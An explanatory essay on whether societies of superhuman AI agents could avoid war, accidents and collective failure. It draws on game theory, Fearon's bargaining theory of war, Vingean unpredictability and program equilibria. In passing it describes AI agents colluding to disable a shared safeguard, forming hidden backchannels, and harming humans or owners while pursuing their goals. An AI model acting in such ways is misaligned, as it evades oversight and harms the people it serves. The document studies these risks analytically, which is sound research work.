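# Whether societies of superhuman AI agents could manage their own risks

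## What a society of superhuman agents is, and what it means for one to fail

A society of superhuman agents is a hypothetical population of many AI systems that affect one another and share rules or resources. Each system is better than the best humans at nearly everything that matters to its goals. Researchers in AI safety and game theory take the idea seriously partly because developers already run AI agents in large numbers, and partly because large collectives of agents are one plausible route to superintelligence. The question is whether such a society could avoid war, accidents, the ruin of its shared resources and the loss of its own values, which is separate from whether humans would fare well alongside it.

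A superhuman agent is an AI system that pursues goals over time and outperforms the best humans in nearly every task that matters to those goals. This definition is adapted from one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 1997, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote in an Alignment Forum encyclopedia entry: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". It is slightly weaker than Bostrom's because the agent need not excel at tasks unrelated to its goals.

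In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom later distinguished three ways of being that much smarter, which are summarized in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. At a thousand times human speed, it does nearly three years of thinking in a day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The article *are corporations superintelligent* illustrates the difference between these forms by pointing out that a company can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute.

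Each form could in time build the others, so Bostrom expects all three to end up able to do the same things. Inside a society, though, an agent's advantage depends on whom it is compared with. An agent that is a thousand times faster than humans has no speed advantage over a neighbour that is just as fast. Superhuman agents would also have limits. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define superintelligence roughly as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years, and they still expect physics and computational complexity to constrain any such system.

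Present systems are superhuman in many respects, but Genewein and colleagues judge them not yet general enough. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human AI research staff would probably arrive during 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from the same month, disputes such forecasts because data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks agents can handle in real research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest.

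### Where one agent ends and a society begins

An agent society consists of many agents that make separate decisions, may have separate goals, affect one another, and share rules or resources. Several other arrangements look like one from the outside.

The most important term is the singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge would each qualify. Like a liberal state, a singleton can contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, so a society can exist inside one. By contrast, *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single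 AI or agent takes over the world.

Bostrom stretches the concept further. If all advanced agents came to hold the same basic values, or if a moral code spread because its followers favoured one another, he would count the result as a singleton too. He thinks that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve certain problems, including arms races and a scramble for the resources of space, and that all singletons have the ability to solve them. But under a definition this broad, the claim that only singletons solve coordination problems is close to a tautology, because any group of agents that coordinates well enough becomes a singleton. The term is more useful in its narrower sense, which requires an authority that can bind the singleton's members, whether that authority is one agent or a union of many.

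A team of agents has a single controller that can overrule the others, while a society does not. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. An orchestrating agent sends one agent to find company filings, a second to extract the figures and a third to analyse the trend, then writes the summary itself. These agents are a team because the orchestrator controls the work. If it were removed and the other three sold their services to whoever paid, they would form a small market, which is a society.

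| Arrangement | Who decides | Goals | Agent society? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent running many copies | One plan, which every copy carries out | One | No |
| Team under a controller | Members act, and the controller can overrule them | The controller's | No, while control holds |
| Many agents with no authority above them | Each agent | Possibly different | Yes |
| Many agents inside a singleton | Each agent, within limits that the top authority enforces | Possibly different | Yes |

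Genewein and colleagues stress that digital systems permit exact copying of memory as well as code, and they allow that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances. This makes agents hard to count. If a developer makes a million copies of one model and gives each its own task and memory, it is hard to say whether they are one agent or a million.

Copies of a model are nearly identical when they are made, and Tomašev and colleagues list descent from one base model among the things that reduce misalignment within a collective. Whether the copies then become rivals depends on how the developer words their task. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes identical preferences from symmetric ones. Two agents who both want a prize that only one can win have symmetric preferences, and they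 are rivals. A thousand copies told to "make your port profitable" are rivals too, because each has a different port, even though they share the same weights and instruction. Copies told to make world shipping run smoothly all want the same outcome, so their goals don't conflict.

Copies of the same model can still fail to coordinate, because their experience differs. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 make way for emergency vehicles. The unmodified copies failed in 2 of 40 simulations. After the researchers trained one copy on American conventions (pull over to the right) and the other on Indian ones (pull over to the left), the pair failed in 31 of 40. The researchers built in the clash on purpose, the models were weak by current standards, and a chance to confer would probably have solved the problem, but the copies did fail despite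 their shared origin and aim.

The million copies are a society once each acts on its own information and no common plan or controller settles what it does. If their goals are identical, the society has no conflicts of interest, which is unusual and rather fortunate. If one controller can halt or overrule any copy, they are a team, but only while that control lasts. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of two incidents with autonomous agents, describes groups and backchannels forming among the agents.

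### Failing oneself and harming others

An internal failure is an outcome that the society's members would have wanted to avoid, given their goals. Harm to outsiders is damage to anyone who is not a member, especially humans. Two hypothetical cases show how far internal failure and harm to outsiders can diverge.

In the first, a few thousand superhuman agents divide up the Earth's industry. Each fears an attack by the others and builds weapons to deter it, until a false alarm sets off a war that destroys the data centres they all run on. All of them would have preferred almost any division of territory to this, so the society has failed by its own standards. It would have failed even if humans in remote places survived and prospered.

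In the second, the agents sign, verify and keep treaties. They share out energy, settle disputes in court and never fight. But none of their treaties includes a human party, so they also cover the farmland with solar panels, and humanity starves. Nothing has gone wrong by the agents' own standards. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) starts from human precedents for this, such as Viking raiders and feudal lords, and looks for conditions under which the strong might restrain themselves. Whether many agents would protect humans better than one is a separate dispute.

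Real cases will be harder to classify, because whether one counts as an internal failure depends on what the society's members want. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical in which competing booking agents make phantom restaurant reservations to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' own agents respond by overbooking, and the result is empty tables in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people unable to dine. This is an internal failure if the booking agents want their users to have dinner, but not if they want only confirmed reservations, because then they have succeeded and only the diners have lost out.

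Goals can also change. An agent that has lost its original values may be content with the result, so to judge whether a society has kept its values, we have to use the goals its members held before the change.

### How everyone can lose without anyone making a mistake

The standard model of collective loss is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves or arm. Higher numbers mean that an outcome better serves an agent's own goals.

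| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A arms** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by arming. Arming is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice. So both arm and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had restrained.

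That result is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. An agent that disarmed alone would drop from a payoff of 1 to 0. But both agents would do better if both showed restraint, so the result is not on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Neither agent has miscalculated. A smarter agent facing the same payoffs, with no way to bind itself or the other, would make the same choice.

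The answer can change if the game may continue for more rounds. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another, and that both agents follow the rule "restrain until the other arms, then arm in every later round". An agent that keeps to the rule expects a total of 3/(1 − *d*). One that breaks it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping to the rule is therefore at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more. But arming in every round is also an equilibrium, so a long future makes peace possible but not certain. Trivedi and colleagues worry about this situation because they hold that the danger in most coordination problems is settling into a bad equilibrium, rather than failing to reach any equilibrium.

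If A and B are copies, A may be confident that B reasons exactly as it does, and conclude that B will make the same choice. Let *p* be the probability that B's choice matches A's, whichever choice A makes. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to A and arming is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Hammond and colleagues trace this reasoning to Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality; philosophers call the general theory evidential decision theory. Critics usually reply that A's choice does not cause B's, and that arming leaves A better off whichever choice B makes.

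### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds, according to what the agents want and whether their cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to act together, as with the two drivers. Conflict covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose goals partly overlap and partly diverge. This is much broader than the everyday meaning, and includes lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake, even without violence. Collusion is unwelcome cooperation. Their example is the German petrol market, where the adoption of price-setting algorithms raised margins by 28 per cent in places with two competing stations.

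Miscoordination and conflict are internal failures because they leave the agents worse off than they could have been. Collusion usually isn't, because the members who collude benefit at the expense of outsiders, as the petrol stations profited at the expense of drivers. It becomes an internal failure when some members collude against the rest, for example by disabling a safeguard the whole society relies on. The taxonomy counts collusion as a failure in both cases because it defines failure partly by the behaviour designers intended, while internal failure depends only on what members want.

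Discussing war requires a narrower term than conflict in this broad sense. A conflict is costly if *all* parties would have preferred some other available outcome. A war is not costly in this sense if the winner gains more from it than any settlement could have given it, however badly the losers suffer. The Pareto standard doesn't require fairness either, since an outcome in which one agent owns everything can lie on the Pareto frontier.

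Accidents fit the three categories poorly. Hammond and colleagues cover failures caused by incompetence or vulnerability in a separate list of seven risk factors, which includes private information, errors that spread through a network, and difficulty making credible commitments. A society of agents with no conflicts of interest could still devastate a continent if all its members had copied the same faulty reactor design.

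### The two claims

One side of the debate holds that greater capability removes most causes of internal failure. An internal failure is by definition something the members want to avoid, and more capable agents are better at avoiding it because they foresee costs earlier, find bargains that a human negotiator would miss, and check more reliably whether others are keeping their word. On this view, human wars and accidents are weak evidence about how superhuman agents would fare. Hammond and colleagues do not accept the general claim, but they grant parts of it. They expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, and they note that AI systems could search a wider range of settlements, monitor agreements and mediate disputes.

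The other side argues that some causes of failure do not depend on capability, and that greater capability adds new ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs cause the problem, and thinking harder does not change them. Trivedi and colleagues write that intelligence "does not dissolve this problem" and that higher capability may worsen it, because agents that exploit opportunities more effectively can destabilise existing arrangements faster. More capable agents could also build more destructive weapons, make threats they cannot take back, and copy one flaw into a million successors. Hammond and colleagues compare such agents to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

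## What can be inferred about agents far more capable than the reasoner

People who argue that superhuman agents would or would not keep the peace cannot work out what those agents would actually do, because the agents could out-think them. Either conclusion therefore needs some other basis.

Science-fiction writers ran into this problem early. When Vernor Vinge tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected the story, saying nobody could write it. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes Vinge's later remark that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". Others, including Bostrom, replied that we can still predict some things about that future.

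### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Vinge's principle holds that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less capable agents cannot predict the exact moves of more capable ones. *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, argues for this using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could tell where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play at least as well by making that move yourself. Since you can't play that well, you can't predict its moves.

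Yampolskiy turns this into a proof by contradiction that no person can predict every decision of a superintelligence. Many single decisions may still be easy to guess, such as an obvious recapture in chess, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical predictions can beat chance. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. That is true in theory, but it would take far too long, so the principle applies to people with limited time and no machine to help them.

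*Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical world, where an observer can tell apart only *k* combinations of an entity's state and its surroundings. If the entity's intelligence, as the paper measures it, is greater than *k*, the observer must at some point see it behave differently in situations that look the same, and so cannot predict it.

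Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it would try to win and expected it to play well. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure that it will achieve its goal. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each possibility for Deep Blue's next move, and a second machine picks its moves at random with those probabilities. He has the same expectations about each machine's next move, but he expects Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found something he missed, while a surprising move by the random machine is probably a blunder.

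Standard theory has trouble describing how to reason about a more capable agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Such a reasoner would already have computed the chess computer Deep Blue's next move. Researchers have only limited models of how a reasoner without logical omniscience should think about a smarter agent, including a successor it builds itself.

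Chess ratings put numbers on the spectator's confidence. Under the Elo system, a player's expected score depends only on *D*, the player's rating minus the opponent's. The formula, which the Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* sets out, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

The Elo formula gives a chess player with a 400-point lead an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a player with an 800-point lead 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, so an expected score of 0.91 is not quite a 91 per cent chance of winning. Someone who has never played chess can use the formula to pick the likely winner without being able to predict that player's next move.

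*The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) compared such predictions with the results of 1.54 million games. FIDE, the international chess federation, publishes the official predictions in a table that differs slightly from the formula (FIDE, 2023).

| Rating lead | Formula | FIDE's table | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.80 | 0.80 | about 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00, for leads of 700 to 900 |

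Chess favourites did slightly worse than predicted at moderate rating gaps. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports a later count by Sonas, in which players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 96.5 per cent in 199 games against opponents rated below 2000. The rating formula predicts about 97 per cent for the smallest of those gaps and more for the rest. Predicting results from ability therefore works well in chess but slightly overestimates the stronger player, even though chess has fixed rules and a long record of past games. Nobody has a comparable record for superhuman agents in diplomacy or war.

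### Why the inference weakens in a society

Deep Blue's programmers could be confident that it would win because they expected it to play better than its opponents. In a society of superhuman agents, many may be about equally capable, especially if they descend from the same model. When two chess players have equal Elo ratings, each has an expected score of 0.5, so a spectator who can't predict their moves can't predict the winner either.

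When agents compete for something only one can have, adding more agents lowers the limit on their average chance of success. If ten agents each want sole control of the asteroid belt, their chances add up to at most 1, so the average is at most one in ten, however capable they are. "A superhuman agent gets what it wants" may be a good rule for one such agent among much weaker ones, but it can't be true of all ten.

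If the agents' goals conflict only in part, they could all do well or, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, all do badly. Trivedi and colleagues argue that when several adaptive agents interact, how well each one does depends on the whole system and can't be inferred from its own abilities. Since such a system generally has several equilibria, even an analyst who knew every agent's goals might be unable to predict the outcome.

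Trivedi and colleagues doubt that AI systems trained on past data could reliably predict one another's behavior. Deploying capable agents creates situations that have no precedent in the data. Agents also anticipate one another's predictions and change their behavior in response, and the possible combinations of beliefs and goals soon become too numerous to model. More computing power would help with the last problem, but rivals also become harder to model as they improve. It is therefore unclear whether agents would predict one another any better if all of them became more capable, though they might if they could inspect one another's code.

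The single-agent inference is reasonable for a society whose members want the same thing and can act together. A thousand superhuman agents that all want to deflect a comet are in much the same position as a grandmaster playing a beginner. But the debate is largely about whether a society of such agents can act together, so assuming that it can would beg the question.

### Which claims survive a capability gap

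Some kinds of claim are much more reliable than others when the agents are far more capable than the person reasoning about them. Mathematical impossibilities are the most reliable, followed by physical limits, equilibrium results that hold for any set of strategies, arguments from incentives, and finally analogies with humans.

Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites, proves that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. So no agent, however capable, can build a detector that can always tell from another agent's code whether that agent will ever break a treaty. But a society of agents might not need a detector that works on all possible programs, because agents that want others to trust them could write their code in a restricted form that is easier to check.

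Physical limits are nearly as secure. Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* to argue that some tasks have a low performance ceiling for any intelligence. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand.

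Claims of this kind assume that known physics is correct in the relevant domain. *Strong uncontainability*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, gives an example: no agent should be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals, because we know the rules of chemistry and where they come from. But the entry also raises the possibility that we, like earlier generations, do not have the true laws of the universe.

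Some results in game theory hold whatever strategies the players have, including strategies that no analyst has thought of. Suppose A and B have the same options and information and compete for a prize of fixed value, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. In any equilibrium, each expects half of the prize. If A expected less than half, A could switch to B's strategy. Both would then expect half, so A would gain by switching, which means the original strategies were not an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to B.

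This proof does not depend on what the strategies are, so it applies to superhuman agents as well as to us. But it assumes that the agents reach an equilibrium and that their contest cannot damage the prize. War violates the second assumption because it destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, and both may end up with far less than half.

Arguments from incentives are less secure because they depend on what the agents want and what they can do. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's expectation that competing agents would be partly predictable from economic rationality. For example, energy and computing hardware are useful for almost any goal, so we would expect agents with different goals to compete for them. This prediction assumes that the agents pursue their goals coherently and that the analyst has the payoffs roughly right. An option the analyst missed, such as an easy way to make binding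 promises, could reverse the conclusion.

Observers who know an agent's goal and competence may still be unable to predict its choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments, X and Y, to maximise a known score. The AI has learned the true effects of both on ordinary patients, and observers have seen all the results. It then receives patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. At least two models of the world fit everything the observers have seen. In one, X would now score 0.8 on average and Y 0.2, while in the other X would score 0.4 and Y 0.8. The observers don't know which model the AI has learned, so they can't rule out either choice. In other cases they can rule out some choices, particularly if the new circumstances were common in the earlier data.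 The problem would arise even if the AI were no smarter than the observers.

Analogies with humans are the weakest kind of claim. Human rivals often settle disputes by treaty, but inferring that superhuman agents will too assumes that whatever makes treaties work among humans would also be present among the agents. Humans grow old, cannot copy themselves and cannot inspect one another's minds. AI agents may differ in all these respects, which could make treaties either easier or harder to keep. However, humans have built nuclear weapons and still fought wars, so agents clever enough to build such weapons are not necessarily clever enough to avoid wars.

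The more robust kinds of claim tend to be less informative. For example, Rice's theorem does not settle whether the agents will fight, and most arguments on that question are less robust because they rely on incentives.

### Options that nobody listed

An analyst may also overlook some of the agents' options. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes situations in which we cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in our minds. Whether we can depends on the domain. A novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. If a superhuman agent can't affect anything outside the game, it has no advantage at tic-tac-toe, because humans can play perfectly too. But Yudkowsky imagines an agent that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

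In stronger cases, we wouldn't recognise the winning strategy even if we saw it. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone from the tenth century how to cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. Even if you showed them the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure relates to temperature.

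*Rich domain*, a related entry on the Alignment Forum, describes such surprises as most likely in domains that are too large and irregular for us to search and whose known rules don't set firm limits on what an agent can achieve. It places tic-tac-toe at one end of a spectrum and the human brain, the internet and the real world towards the other. Politics among superhuman agents would presumably belong with the real world.

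Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* observes that if we don't know all the rules of a domain, we may be unable to put a low upper bound on how well an agent could do there. This undermines many arguments that superhuman agents *cannot* solve a problem. Suppose an analyst lists ten ways to verify a disarmament treaty, shows how a cheat could defeat each of them, and concludes that superhuman agents could not verify one either. The analyst has shown only that those ten methods fail. An argument that the agents cannot succeed must also rule out methods that nobody has listed, which a theorem or a physical limit can do.

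An analyst's inability to list the options open to far more capable agents also undermines arguments that they *will surely* solve the problem. The unlisted options would include new ways to hide weapons as well as new ways to find them. An extra option does no harm to a single rational agent acting alone, which can ignore it, but it can leave a group of agents worse off. If neither agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma could arm, both would get 3. When both can arm, both do, and each gets 1. The analyst therefore can't tell whether the unlisted options would, on balance, make the society safer.

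### If a solution exists, will the agents find it?

People who expect superhuman agents to manage their own risks often argue that if a solution exists, the agents will find it. But a solution that the agents find may still come too late, or they may decline to use it. To conclude that they will avoid a particular failure, we need a positive answer to each of four questions:

1. Does a solution exist?
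2. Could the agents discover it with the information and computing power they have?
3. Could they discover it and put it into effect before the failure occurs?
4. Would each agent whose cooperation is needed have an incentive to adopt it?

No universal detector of treaty-breakers exists. A 256-bit encryption key does exist, and an agent that guessed it could confirm the guess at once, but there are about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try one by one. Private information can also make a solution impossible to find, since no amount of thought will reveal a rival's secret if the rival has left no evidence of it.

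Thinking faster gives the agents more time to plan before a comet arrives. It helps less against dangers that come from other agents, which may have sped up as well. Some solutions also need experiments or construction, which take time however fast the agents think. Trivedi and colleagues add that once a society has tipped into a bad equilibrium, escape may be very difficult or impossible, so a solution that arrives late may be useless.

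In a Prisoner's Dilemma over whether to arm, cooperation fails only because of incentives. Both agents could immediately see that the solution is mutual restraint and carry it out, but each does better by arming, whatever the other does.

An optimist can reply that the agents would change the incentives. Suppose they set up an institution that reliably takes 3 from any agent that arms. Restraint is then better for A whatever B does, since A gets 3 rather than 2 if B restrains, and 0 rather than −2 if B arms. Trivedi and colleagues agree that large-scale cooperation depends on institutions that change incentives like this. But the institution is also a proposed solution, so the same four questions apply to it, including whether each agent would rather join than stay outside. Sometimes the answer will be yes, but that has to be argued separately.

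Greater capability helps agents most with finding solutions and acting quickly. It cannot produce a solution where none is possible, and it could improve or worsen their incentives. The conclusion that they could manage their own risks depends on four conditions, and it may be false even if each condition probably holds. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent.

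That figure is for one proposed solution, though, and the agents may have many to choose from. Only one has to pass all four tests, so anyone who claims that the society is bound to fail has to show that every possible solution fails at least one test, including solutions no human has thought of.

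## The argument that more capable agents would avoid war with one another

The most developed argument that superhuman agents would avoid war with one another draws on the study of war between states. War destroys things that both sides want, so if both sides could roughly foresee how a war would end, they would do better to agree on a similar division without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, found two main reasons why rational leaders don't always do this: they hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, and they can't trust each other to keep a deal. *Conflict*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, applies the same reasons to AI agents. Optimists think superhuman agents could deal with both problems because, as software, they can let others inspect them and bind themselves to agreements in ways that a government can't.

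### Why some settlement nearly always beats war

Suppose that A and B both want a prize worth 1, which they can divide however they like. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and each side suffers damage worth 0.1. A therefore expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

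In general, if A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would do damage *a* to A and *b* to B, both would rather accept any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* than fight. The range is as wide as the combined damage, so more destructive wars leave more room for a deal.

Fearon's proof needs three assumptions. First, both sides must know that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, neither side can prefer a fifty-fifty chance of winning everything or nothing to getting half for certain. Third, the prize must be divisible. The third assumption looks the weakest, since some prizes, such as a throne, can't be shared. Fearon replies that rivals can usually pay compensation, bring in other issues or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts.

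Superhuman agents could replace war with a lottery. If A gets the whole prize with probability 0.6 and nobody fights, A expects 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would expect from fighting, and B expects 0.4 instead of 0.3. They might not have to agree on the odds if both trusted a simulation of the war and accepted its result. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) describes a related idea from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, called a safe Pareto improvement. The people who deploy the agents change the agents' options and incentives so that no deployer ends up worse off, without having to predict how the agents will play.

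Fearon uses the bargaining range to criticise several familiar explanations of war. The lack of an authority above states doesn't explain why they pass up a settlement that both would prefer, and neither does each state's expectation that it will gain more from war than it loses. The same applies to a society of agents without a singleton. Fearon sets aside wars that leaders start because they are irrational or because the losses fall on other people, although he thinks these causes matter in practice. Superhuman agents would presumably be less prone to wishful thinking and nationalist fervour, which supports the optimists' case. But an agent that fights with its owner's resources could still start a war because the losses would fall on its owner.

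### When one side has a secret

Now suppose that A doesn't know how strong B is. B has a one in five chance of being strong, in which case it would win a war with probability 0.7. Otherwise B is weak and would win with probability 0.4. Each side still loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, so a strong B will accept no less than 0.6 of the prize, and a weak B no less than 0.3. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

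| A's offer to B | If B is weak (80 per cent) | If B is strong (20 per cent) | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | B accepts, A keeps 0.4 | B accepts, A keeps 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | B accepts, A keeps 0.7 | B fights, A expects 0.2 | 0.60 |

A does best to offer 0.3 and run a 20 per cent risk of war. If B turns out to be strong, they fight, and both end up worse off than under any division that gave B between 0.6 and 0.8, even though neither made a mistake given what it knew.

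B can't convince A that it is strong just by saying so, because a weak B would say the same, since being believed would double its share from 0.3 to 0.6. For a version in which A is unsure of B's costs of fighting, Fearon proves that nothing B says changes the risk of war, as long as A doesn't pick its demands at random. Actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing because a weak state would hesitate to take them, but it would hesitate partly because they might start a war.

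Rivals may also disagree about their odds of winning. If A puts its own chance at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A wants at least 0.5 of the prize and B at least 0.6, which add up to more than the whole prize. Russia and Japan were in a similar position in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had merely claimed this, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

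### When a promise would not hold

War can also break out when neither side has a secret. Suppose that A and B must divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. A would win a war now with probability 0.6, but B is building a huge data centre that will reduce this probability to 0.2 from the second period onwards. The winner of a war takes the prize in all remaining periods, and each side loses 1 from the fighting. In every period, B proposes a division, and A accepts it or attacks.

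If A attacks now, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits until the second period, its expected payoff from war is only 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8, so B needs to give it no more than 0.8 in total from then on. Even if B handed over the entire prize in the first period, A would end up with 1.8, less than the 5 it expects from attacking now.

| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks now | 5 | 3 |
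| Peace, with B giving up the whole first prize | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| A deal that gives A 0.6 in every period, if B kept it | 6 | 4 |

Both would prefer the deal to war, and B would sign it. But once its data centre is running, B can take 8.2 of the remaining 9 instead of the 3.6 that the deal allows. A foresees this, so it attacks now.

Fearon's own version has no last period, and B is the side in decline, but the reasoning is the same. He emphasises that the declining side fights to avoid a bad peace later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. German leaders had this kind of worry about Russia's growth before 1914, though Fearon doubts that it alone caused the First World War. As a partial remedy, he mentions that a rising state can give away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals make matching gains.

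A large advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first but 0.45 if B does, and that each side's losses from fighting equal 0.1 of what is in dispute. A then needs at least 0.65 of it to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 0.45, so no division satisfies both. Repeated play doesn't help sustain cooperation here the way it can in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the victim of a successful surprise attack may not survive to retaliate.

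### Letting a rival look inside

If A could verify B's strength, it would offer 0.3 to a weak B and slightly more than 0.6 to a strong one, and there would be no war. A's expected payoff would rise from 0.60 to almost 0.64.

Software agents might be able to inspect one another much more thoroughly than human inspectors can. B could show A its code, or A could send a copy of itself into B's facilities to examine everything, report only "weak" or "strong", and then delete itself. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests a similar arrangement for goals, in which a group of agents could submit their code to a program that reveals only what each agent wants.

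A weak B would rather hide its weakness, but it may gain nothing by refusing inspection. If strong agents can prove their strength, A will assume that any agent that refuses is weak. Economists call this unraveling.

Sometimes even a strong agent has good reason to refuse inspection. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example in which inspection also exposes a weak point. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a strong B has a weak point in one of two places. If A makes a sneak attack on the right place, A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.2. If A attacks the wrong place, A loses 0.15. Without inspection, A won't risk a sneak attack. After an inspection, A would offer B 0.6 and then attack the weak point, leaving B with 0.4. B expects 0.6 from keeping its secret and fighting, so it refuses inspection, and the two go to war even though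 B could have proved its strength.

Their solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each agent first submits a device that will act for it and can respond to the other agent's device. If A's device is the agreed one, B's device reveals everything and accepts the agreed division; otherwise it reveals nothing and fights. A's device divides the prize according to B's true strength and never attacks B's weak point. B can safely disclose this information because it does so only to a device that won't exploit it.

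DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support a wide range of outcomes as equilibria, provided each outcome is feasible and gives every agent at least what it could expect if the others punished it. The range includes outcomes that waste nothing on war, even when an agent without such devices would have had an incentive to lie. The proof assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure, that the agents have the same prior beliefs and trust a common source of random numbers, and that the devices bind them. DiGiovanni and Clifton present this result as an upper bound on how well advanced agents could cooperate, and say current systems don't have these abilities.

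### Two programs that read each other

One such device is a program that reads other programs. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one. His example uses a program that *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls CliqueBot. It restrains itself if the other program's text is identical to its own, and arms otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier for arming and restraint, two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program faces an opponent that arms, and gets at most 1.

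Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet generalised this in 2010 to many kinds of conditional commitment. Each player's device carries out an agreed action if the other players' devices are the expected ones, and otherwise punishes those players. DiGiovanni and Clifton built on that work by adding private information.

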